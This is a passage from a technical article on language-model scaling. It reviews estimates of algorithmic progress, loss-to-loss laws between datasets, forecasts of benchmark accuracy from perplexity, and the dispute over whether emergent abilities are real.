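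They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. To reach 2.5 nats, it needed 29 times less. The gain grew because the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. If the reducible loss follows a power law with exponent γ_old for the old method and γ_new for the new one, the gain over an old budget of C is:

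gain ∝ C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

The gain is constant when the exponents are equal. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, chosen here for illustration, it grows by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 10× at 10¹⁷ FLOP becomes 100× at 10²² FLOP.

A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every size tested. Switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute saved more at larger scales. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model from Google.

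Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the efficiency gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360× at that scale, with 352× from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× from the better division of compute and 2.6× from all other changes. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

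The exact multipliers are very uncertain, because the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. But the multiplier rose from 7.9× to 29× within the range they tested, so a single multiplier can't describe the change from LSTMs to transformers.

Because of this, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can include gains that come only from increasing compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique revised in February 2026, describes a hypothetical field that switches to transformers in 2018 and afterwards only increases compute. If the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold with scale, the usual method counts this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, although nobody has improved them. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar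 example using mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that activate only some of their parameters for each token. These models gain 63% a year over LSTMs as compute grows, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2×, so the yearly growth against that baseline is zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute has grown enough to exploit them. It also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. If so, the past link between algorithmic gains and scale might not hold in a field whose compute stopped growing.

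Small experiments are less reliable for choosing methods when gains depend on scale, because they may undervalue a method whose advantage appears only with more compute, or favour one whose advantage later disappears. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. It is much safer to test a method at several sizes and check whether the gain changes than to test it at only one.

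### Better data and the choice of target

Better algorithms and better training text both reduce the compute needed to reach the target, so the compute calculation can't separate them. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the usual name for the gain, "algorithmic progress", is therefore misleading. In Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' central fit, nearly all progress comes from the use of data. This is consistent with Millidge's argument, but the split between data and parameters is too uncertain to be good evidence for it.

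Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, all with the same tokenizer. They compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss would have been unfair to models trained on different text. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

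Using the newest data and the newest recipe together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is less than the 44× you would get by multiplying the two separate gains. The balance between data and recipe gains may also differ for larger models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have limited capacity, and that several recipe improvements mainly keep large training runs stable. They did not test either idea at scale.

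Their results also show that the choice of target can change the ranking. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model, gave a lower held-out loss than the GPT-2 recipe but worse benchmark scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP. This may be noise, since GPT-NeoX had scored better at the smaller budgets. The effect is clearer with the Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers. Training on it gave much worse scores than training on a small set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks are mostly questions in ordinary English, and a programming test might well have reversed the result.

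The published rates therefore measure different things:

| Estimate | Period | Target | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Perplexity on three old test sets | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, as typical compute grows | 2.1× | No interval |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× |
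| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up on a benchmark index | 16× (median) | 2–30,000× across levels |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The first two rows are the most relevant to forecasting perplexity, but even these mix the effect of better algorithms with that of more compute or better data. A developer can get a better estimate by measuring the gain on its own text at several compute budgets. A gain from architecture probably carries over to other text, because architecture hardly changes how loss on one text relates to loss on another. A gain from better data carries over less well, because it depends on how closely the new data resembles the target text.

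## How perplexity on one kind of text predicts perplexity on another

A scaling law forecasts the loss on held-out text from the training source, but people use models on other kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues gave early evidence that the loss on one kind tracks the loss on another. They trained their models only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on Wikipedia, Common Crawl and two collections of books. The loss on each fell smoothly as the models grew, staying above the loss on the training source by a roughly constant amount.

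Kaplan and colleagues compared fully trained models of various sizes with one large model partway through training. Models with the same loss on the training source had nearly the same loss on other text, whether or not they were fully trained. The number of layers made no difference either.

The penalty was only approximately constant, growing very slowly with model size in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues also describe the losses as power laws with nearly identical exponents, which would keep their ratio constant, not their difference. If the two losses are 3.0 and 3.3 and the lower one falls to 2.4, the other would fall to 2.70 with a constant difference and 2.64 with a constant ratio. These distinctions hardly matter over a short range, but they do in a long extrapolation. The test collections were also fairly similar to the training source, so the results provide little evidence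 about more distant text such as program code.

### Accuracy on the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found a similar regularity in image recognition. It evaluated 204 models built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The tests included ImageNetV2, which reproduces the original test set with new photographs. All 78 standard models did worse on the new photographs, but their accuracy on the old ones predicted their new scores almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 to two decimal places (1 is a perfect fit). On three other sets of natural images, r² was between 0.83 and 0.95.

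Taori and colleagues used this line to separate robustness from general accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy that the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts that models scoring 90% on the old test will score 76% on the new one. A model that scores 78% instead has an effective robustness of two percentage points. Most techniques intended to make models robust gave no such advantage on natural images. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, which put three of the most accurate models 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. More data was not always enough, since another model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

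*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other image tasks. Stretching both accuracy scales near 0% and 100% made the trends much straighter. Changing a model's settings, training length or number of training images moved it along the trend line but not off it.

They also found that the straight-line relationship clearly failed for detecting tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, about the same as guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data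 do worse on unfamiliar data. A straight-line relationship therefore needs to be checked for each pair of datasets.

### The shifted power law

For language models, the relationship between two losses is often a curve. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed a formula for it, known as a loss-to-loss law. For a model trained on dataset 0 and tested on text 1, the law is:

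L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

- L₀ is the model's loss on held-out text from dataset 0.
- L₁ is the same model's loss on text 1.
- E₀ is the irreducible loss on dataset 0, so L₀ − E₀ is the reducible loss there.
- E₁|₀ is the floor on text 1. It is the loss that would remain for an ideal model with unlimited parameters and unlimited training data from dataset 0.
- K is a fitted constant that scales the reducible loss.
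- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is a fitted exponent that determines how the curve bends.

When K and κ both equal 1, the law reduces to Kaplan's constant penalty of E₁|₀ − E₀. To use the law, one estimates E₀ and E₁|₀ by fitting ordinary scaling laws to the losses on each text, then fits K and κ to the pairs of losses.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets. Four of the datasets were broad collections of mostly web text, one focused on mathematics and science, and one was entirely code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters and used up to 4.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. To test the law beyond this range, they trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using 10²¹ FLOP, about 20 times the largest budget in the fit. The curves generally predicted the losses of these larger models well, although the results were noisier for individual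 tasks than for whole datasets.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

The exponent κ determines whether improvements on the training source become more or less valuable for the other text. This invented example sets E₀ to 1.8, K to 1 and the floor on the other text to 2.0:

| Loss on web text | Other text, κ = 0.5 | Other text, κ = 1 | Other text, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
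| 2.6 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.64 |
| 2.4 | 2.77 | 2.60 | 2.36 |
| 2.2 | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.16 |
| 2.0 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| 1.8 (limit) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The web loss falls by 0.2 nats from each row to the next. With κ = 2, the first of these steps lowers the other loss by 0.36 nats, but the step from 2.2 to 2.0 lowers it by only 0.12, so returns diminish. With κ = 0.5, the same two steps lower it by 0.11 and 0.18 nats, so returns increase. A developer who saw only the first step would overestimate later gains on the text with κ = 2 and underestimate them on the text with κ = 0.5.

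These returns are relative to the web loss, so "increasing returns" does not mean that each extra unit of compute helps more than the last. If the reducible web loss falls as a power of compute with exponent γ, the reducible loss on the other text falls with exponent κ × γ. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible web loss, 51% of the reducible loss on a text with κ = 2, and 16% on one with κ = 0.5. The text with κ = 2 therefore approaches its floor sooner, which is why later improvements on web text reduce its loss so little.

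Most curves between datasets were close to straight, with κ near 1. The clearest exceptions were the curves for models trained on text with little or no code and tested on the all-code dataset. Their code loss fell by less and less as they improved on web text, since even a very good model of English learns only a limited amount about code.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found κ below 1 on multiple-choice tasks, where they measured the loss on the correct answer, given the question. They suggest that such questions may resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn only when they are larger or have trained for longer. This would explain the increasing returns, but they did not test the explanation. The loss also measures only the probability of the correct answer, which can rise steadily without changing how many questions the model gets right.

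### The floor on unfamiliar text

The floor E₁|₀ can be well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on text 1, because even a perfect model of the training data has learned the wrong probabilities for text with different patterns.

Suppose that at some point the training text continues with "color" nine times in ten and "colour" once, while the target text does the opposite. Nothing earlier in the text reveals which spelling the writer uses. A perfect model of the training text gives "colour" a probability of 0.1, so its average loss on the target text is 2.08 nats at that point. A perfect model of the target text has a loss of 0.33. The difference is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and more compute and more data from the same source can't remove it, because the model already fits its training text perfectly.

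Brandfonbrener and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in their extrapolations, even between SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, two fairly similar mixtures of text. A developer who needs a model for contracts or code should therefore include some in the training data, since a better model of general web text would still have a higher floor on that text.

Estimates of the floors are as uncertain as other estimates of irreducible loss. At a loss of 2.0, the two estimates for Hoffmann's data, 1.69 and 1.82, imply a reducible loss of 0.31 or 0.18. Changes to K and κ can compensate for an error in E₀ within the range of the data, but probably not far outside it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues think that when their fits fail, poor estimates of these floors are often the cause, and they expect the same problem in extrapolations beyond 20 times the compute.

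### Predicting the results of a new training set

The same kind of curve can save training runs when a developer changes datasets. Suppose a developer has already fitted a scaling law to many models trained on one dataset. They can train a few small models on the new dataset and pair each with an earlier model that has the same number of parameters and training tokens. Each model's loss is measured on its own training source, so the floor is now the irreducible loss of the new dataset:

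loss on dataset 1, trained on 1 = K × (loss on dataset 0, trained on 0 − E₀)^κ + E₁

Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. Both extremes of κ came from the code dataset paired with SlimPajama, one for each direction of prediction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that a straight line extrapolated substantially worse, even though these exponents look close to 1.

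With eight runs on the new dataset, this method gave scaling laws with an R² of 0.986 to 0.991, nearly matching laws fitted to all 88 runs. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone had an R² of 0.928 to 0.975 on five datasets and 0.450 on the sixth. However, these scores measure how well the laws fit the 88 smaller models, not how accurately they forecast a much larger one.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested forecasts at a larger scale by predicting the losses of the 3.3-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tasks. The table shows the average error across five new training sets. The first two methods use the loss of a large model already trained on another dataset, and the third extrapolates only from small models trained on the new dataset.

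| Task | From the earlier model's training loss | From the earlier model's task loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |

Loss-to-loss prediction usually helped, but only slightly. Predictions from training loss were more reliable than predictions from task loss, probably because task loss is noisy and using it to predict another noisy loss increases the error. An error of 10% is also large for a loss, since Gadre and colleagues' forecasts on held-out text were within 0.7%.

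Because the law's curve always rises, the split of compute between parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss on one dataset must also give the lowest loss on the other. The best model size for a compute budget would then be the same on every dataset. This was roughly true of the six datasets, but it conflicts with DeepSeek's finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data, so the rule is probably only a good first guess.

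### What moves the line

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one network design and one training recipe, so they could not tell which choices determine the curve. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which choices matter using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training). They changed one part of the training set-up, retrained the models and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Where they could not train every combination, they used published models that matched in other respects.

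Changing the training data moved the curve most, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved it slightly. Model size, context length and common optimiser settings had almost no effect. Network design also had little effect, even between designs as different as Llama, a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries forward a running summary of the text.

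The paper's conclusion about the tokenizer changed between versions. An earlier version listed it with the training data as a factor that determines the curve. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, which measures loss in bits per byte, tokenizers generally make only a minor difference. One group of published models did fall on a noticeably different curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this may be because those models used weight tying, in which the same table of numbers is used to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test this. The later version is the better guide, but bits per byte is not fully neutral between tokenizers, so the size of the remaining effect is hard to judge.

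The comparison of Llama and Mamba shows how well the pattern holds and where it is only approximate. These models had about 420 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. The version of the Pile used here excludes copyrighted text, FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for their educational value, and C4 is a more general collection of filtered web pages.

| Training data | Design | Loss on own held-out text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag loss | ARC-Easy loss |
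|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.23 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 6.25 |

When trained on the same dataset, the two designs had the same loss on held-out text from that dataset and nearly the same loss on HellaSwag. This pattern did not hold across datasets, as the models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on their own held-out text but the highest on HellaSwag.

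Measuring all the models on the same text does not solve this problem. Models trained on the Pile and C4 had nearly equal losses on FineWeb-Edu, but the C4 models' losses on HellaSwag were about 0.3 lower. Slightly smaller models showed the same gap.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models on no more than about 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than many current models are trained on. They also used checkpoints from the middle of training, before the learning rate had fallen to its final value. They argue that other designs are unlikely to change the curve much, since their experiments covered the main ones in use. That may be too confident, because they cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity related to accuracy on tasks.

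### The perplexity-capability correspondence

These results suggest that if two models trained on the same data reach the same loss, they should perform about equally well on the same tasks. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. It is useful for comparing such models, but not for predicting how well a model with a given loss will do on a particular task.

A developer can therefore judge a new network design by how much compute it needs to reach a given loss, without first predicting every ability. If the new design reaches the same loss as an old one with half the compute, the developer can expect it to have about the same abilities.

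When Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm transformers, they checked how pretraining loss relates to accuracy on several tasks that small models can partly solve, including ARC-Easy. Models of both designs followed the same trend. This supports their use of loss to compare the two designs, but it is a limited test of the general rule because the models were small and the designs differ only in where they rescale the network's internal values. The comparison of Llama with Mamba is a more demanding test.

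That comparison also shows that the correspondence is approximate. The two designs trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on that text, but their ARC-Easy losses were 5.27 and 5.73. Lourie and colleagues state that loss "fully captures capability" when the data stay fixed, a stronger claim than these results support. The rule looks reliable enough for choosing between designs with clearly different losses. When the losses are close, it is safer to test the designs on the tasks directly.

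Lourie and colleagues say that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so they limit their method to research that improves the model without changing the data. For example, a new filter for web pages might raise the loss on the old held-out text and still produce a model that answers more questions correctly.

### Uneven improvement across domains

An average loss can fall steadily while the loss on some kinds of text hardly changes. Magnusson and colleagues designed *Paloma* to reveal such differences. Its domains come from 16 sources and include individual discussion forums, academic fields and programming languages. The target was at least 100,000 tokens per domain, because perplexity varies too much between small samples.

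Larger models and longer training lowered perplexity on nearly all domains, which supports Kaplan and colleagues' finding. However, when models were trained only on Common Crawl, their perplexity on some domains did not fall steadily as they trained on more tokens. A loss-to-loss law can't describe this, since it predicts that loss on other text falls whenever loss on the training source does. Magnusson and colleagues attribute much of the variation between domains to what the training data contain. They also warn that lower perplexity on a domain does not show that the model has the skills people in that domain value.

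A relative scaling law describes how the gap between two kinds of text changes as models grow. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.20 nats on news and 0.40 on a regional dialect, and falls with compute at exponents of 0.15 and 0.10:

| Compute | News | Dialect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times more | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 2.8 |

The difference in nats has shrunk, but the model's error on the dialect has grown from twice its error on news to nearly three times. Whether the model appears to be becoming more even therefore depends on whether one looks at the difference or the ratio. The exponents also determine how much the loss-to-loss curve bends. With news as the starting text, κ is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67.

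Studies of machine translation suggest that the exponents are similar for some kinds of text and different for others. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) tested English-to-German models of 170 to 800 million parameters. For one model design, the loss on several out-of-distribution test sets fell at similar rates as the training data grew. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) fitted a separate law for each subject area and language pair, and the curves differed. The models also seemed better at translating English into German than into French, although the original training data contained twice as many English–French examples. The amount of training text in a language is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the loss in that language falls.

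## How perplexity predicts accuracy on tasks

Researchers have to measure how loss relates to benchmark scores experimentally, because loss alone does not determine a model's score. Some experiments have produced forecasts accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but others have found tasks on which models with lower loss perform worse.

### The correlation across published models

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 published base models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. It compared scores in each area with bits per character on matching text, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding and research papers for mathematics. The text was as recent as possible to limit overlap with the models' training data, and every model had the same amount of context. In all three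 areas, average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

Huang and colleagues call this relationship universal because it held across different tokenizers, network designs and training data. That is surprising, since training data strongly affects how loss on one text relates to loss on another. The wide range of model sizes, from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, probably hides much of the effect of training data. Even with a correlation of −0.95, if the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a model typically lies about 5 points from the line, which is more than the gap between many competing models. Over a narrow range the correlation can almost disappear, as it did among Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 models, which differed only in their tokenizers.

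The relationship may also be curved. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that coding ability followed the logarithm of bits per character. It measured that ability after light extra training intended to make the comparison between base models fair. On such a curve, a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 bits raises the score about one and a half times as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. A straight line fitted to weaker models would therefore underestimate the scores of stronger ones.

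### From loss to average error

Comparing published models shows that loss and accuracy are related, but a developer usually wants to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet. Gadre and colleagues did this with the same set of models they used to study over-training. They related the loss on C4 text to the top-1 error, the share of questions where the model's first choice is wrong, averaged over 17 tasks:

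Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−λL)

Here ε, k and λ are fitted constants, and ε is the error that very weak models approach. Each 0.1-nat drop in loss widens the gap between ε and the model's error by the same percentage, so equal drops in loss reduce the error by increasing amounts.

The forecast takes three steps. The first is to fit a scaling law that predicts loss from compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters. The second is to fit the formula above to the losses and errors of small models. The third is to put the large model's predicted loss into that formula. The table shows the relative difference between the predicted and actual error rates for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

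| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science) | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

Predictions of average accuracy are far more accurate than predictions for single tasks because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. The 0.05% error must be partly luck, since the same method was off by 3.6% for a smaller, heavily over-trained model on the same data. Gadre and colleagues also chose tasks on which at least one model of about 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance, so the average left out tasks that small models can't do at all.

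The models used to forecast task error also took about 11 times as much compute as those used to forecast loss, and a single 1.4-billion-parameter model accounted for about nine tenths of that compute. Without that model, the error of the best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, because the smaller models hadn't reached losses low enough to show the shape of the curve.

### From the loss on correct answers to accuracy

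The average loss on web text includes many tokens unrelated to a given benchmark, so two-stage methods instead use the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, describes such a forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta first fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover higher compute. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score, although this was a single benchmark.

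Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tested a similar method on eight multiple-choice tasks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Their "ladder" was 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the accuracy of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took about 1% of the compute of the two larger models combined.

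The task loss is the number of bits per byte the model needs for the correct answer, given the question. The first stage fits a law of Hoffmann's form to this loss, and the second converts the loss into accuracy:

Accuracy(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

A weak model has a high loss and an accuracy near b, roughly the score from guessing. As loss falls, accuracy rises fastest around L₀ and levels off near a + b. Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints for each task, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the fit reasonable when small models hardly improved.

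The predictions for both large models were within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tasks. Over all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The relative errors at each stage for the 7-billion-parameter model show where predictions went wrong:

| Task | Task loss, from model and data size | Accuracy, from the true task loss | Accuracy, both stages together |
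|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC Challenge, the errors at the two stages added up. On CommonsenseQA, a poor forecast of the loss had less effect on the predicted accuracy. Loss on C4 text worked less well than task loss as the intermediate measure for MMLU and HellaSwag, but it cut the error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss in general, because a task from another field may have little in common with C4.

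They suggest checking in advance how much a task's loss fluctuates between the last checkpoints of a small model. Across ten tasks, including two they had left out of the main test as too noisy, these fluctuations correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second stage. But most of that correlation comes from one of the noisy tasks, WinoGrande. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33, so the check is better at identifying very noisy tasks than at ranking the rest.

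### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy

An invented task with four options shows why an accurate loss forecast can still give a poor accuracy forecast. Suppose that

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(20(L − L*)))

where L* is the loss at the steepest point of the curve. The slope there is 0.75 × 20 ÷ 4 = 3.75 per nat, so an error of 0.02 nats changes the predicted accuracy by about 7.5 points. Elsewhere the same error matters less:

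| Actual loss | Actual accuracy | Prediction if the loss forecast is 0.02 nats too low |
|---|---|---|
| L* + 0.20 | 26.3% | 27.0% |
| L* + 0.10 | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| L* | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| L* − 0.10 | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| L* − 0.20 | 98.7% | 99.1% |

Gadre and colleagues' loss forecasts have errors of about 0.014 nats, and even errors that small would shift the predicted accuracy by about 5 percentage points at the steepest part of this curve. The forecaster also has to estimate L* and the steepness from small models. If all of these models have a loss more than 0.2 nats above L*, their accuracies lie between 25% and about 26%, so ordinary noise can hide the rise completely and many different curves would fit the data equally well.

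### The probability of wrong answers

Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure. For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it splits the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong options (0.2 each), but incorrectly if it gives all 0.6 to one of them. Its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

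This example comes from Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, who studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the calculation of accuracy:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct answer.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options offered.
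4. Count the question as correct if the right option has the highest share.

At each step they measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation for log-probability was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After the third step, which takes the wrong answer options into account, it was above 0.75 on only about 40%, and the fourth step reduced the correlations further.

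Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason for gains and losses to balance. This is compatible with Gadre and colleagues' accurate averages, which combined many different tasks rather than many questions from one task.

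Because the probabilities of wrong options also affect accuracy, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each one separately. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with compute, as the correct answer's does, perhaps because better models assign more probability to any plausible answer. However, for any given probability of the correct answer, the wrong options' probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude, which makes them hard to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues had little success with a simpler version of the idea. When they used an intermediate loss that took wrong answers into account, the error of their MMLU forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

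### Loss thresholds

As loss falls, accuracy on some tasks stays at chance over a wide range before it starts to rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested checkpoints on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against training loss. Scores from models of different sizes fell on the same curve, which supports the idea that perplexity predicts capability among models that share the same data, tokenizer and design.

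As the loss fell, accuracy improved steadily from the start on eight tasks, including HellaSwag and questions about a given passage. On four others (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and two versions of the GSM8K school mathematics problems), it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. All of them stayed close to chance on these four tasks, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted no progress.

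The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text mixture and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. Question format may also matter. Bhagia and colleagues note that models can't reliably answer with an option's letter until they have several billion parameters, although smaller models give useful results when each option's text is scored separately. But Du and colleagues' reading comprehension test had a similar format to MMLU and showed no threshold, so they attribute the difference between the two tests mainly to difficulty.

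### Are sudden gains real?

Du and colleagues' results are part of a dispute about emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the definition from Wei and colleagues (2022), in which an ability is emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth progress.

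The argument is easiest to see for answers that must match exactly. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like no progress. The same increase in p, from 0.7 to 0.9, raises the score to 35%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which a model passes a test when a hidden score exceeds a threshold. The model's result can then jump from 0 to 1 while the hidden score rises gradually.

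Du and colleagues answered by using continuous scores on MMLU and the Chinese examinations. The probability of the correct option still began to rise only after the loss had fallen below the threshold. They also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options, so lower is better. The Brier score began to fall earlier, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned more answers. With four options, a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 2, and one that gives every option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. A model can therefore improve its score a great deal just by spreading its probabilities more evenly.

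*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides different evidence for real jumps. Small models learned addition from different random starting points and were tested on problems of unfamiliar length. Their scores fell into separate clusters. To rule out an effect of exact matching, the study used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, and the clusters remained. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. Those measures describe the model's word lengths, vocabulary and probabilities, not its success at tasks, so they are weaker evidence about benchmark scores. The same paper notes that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

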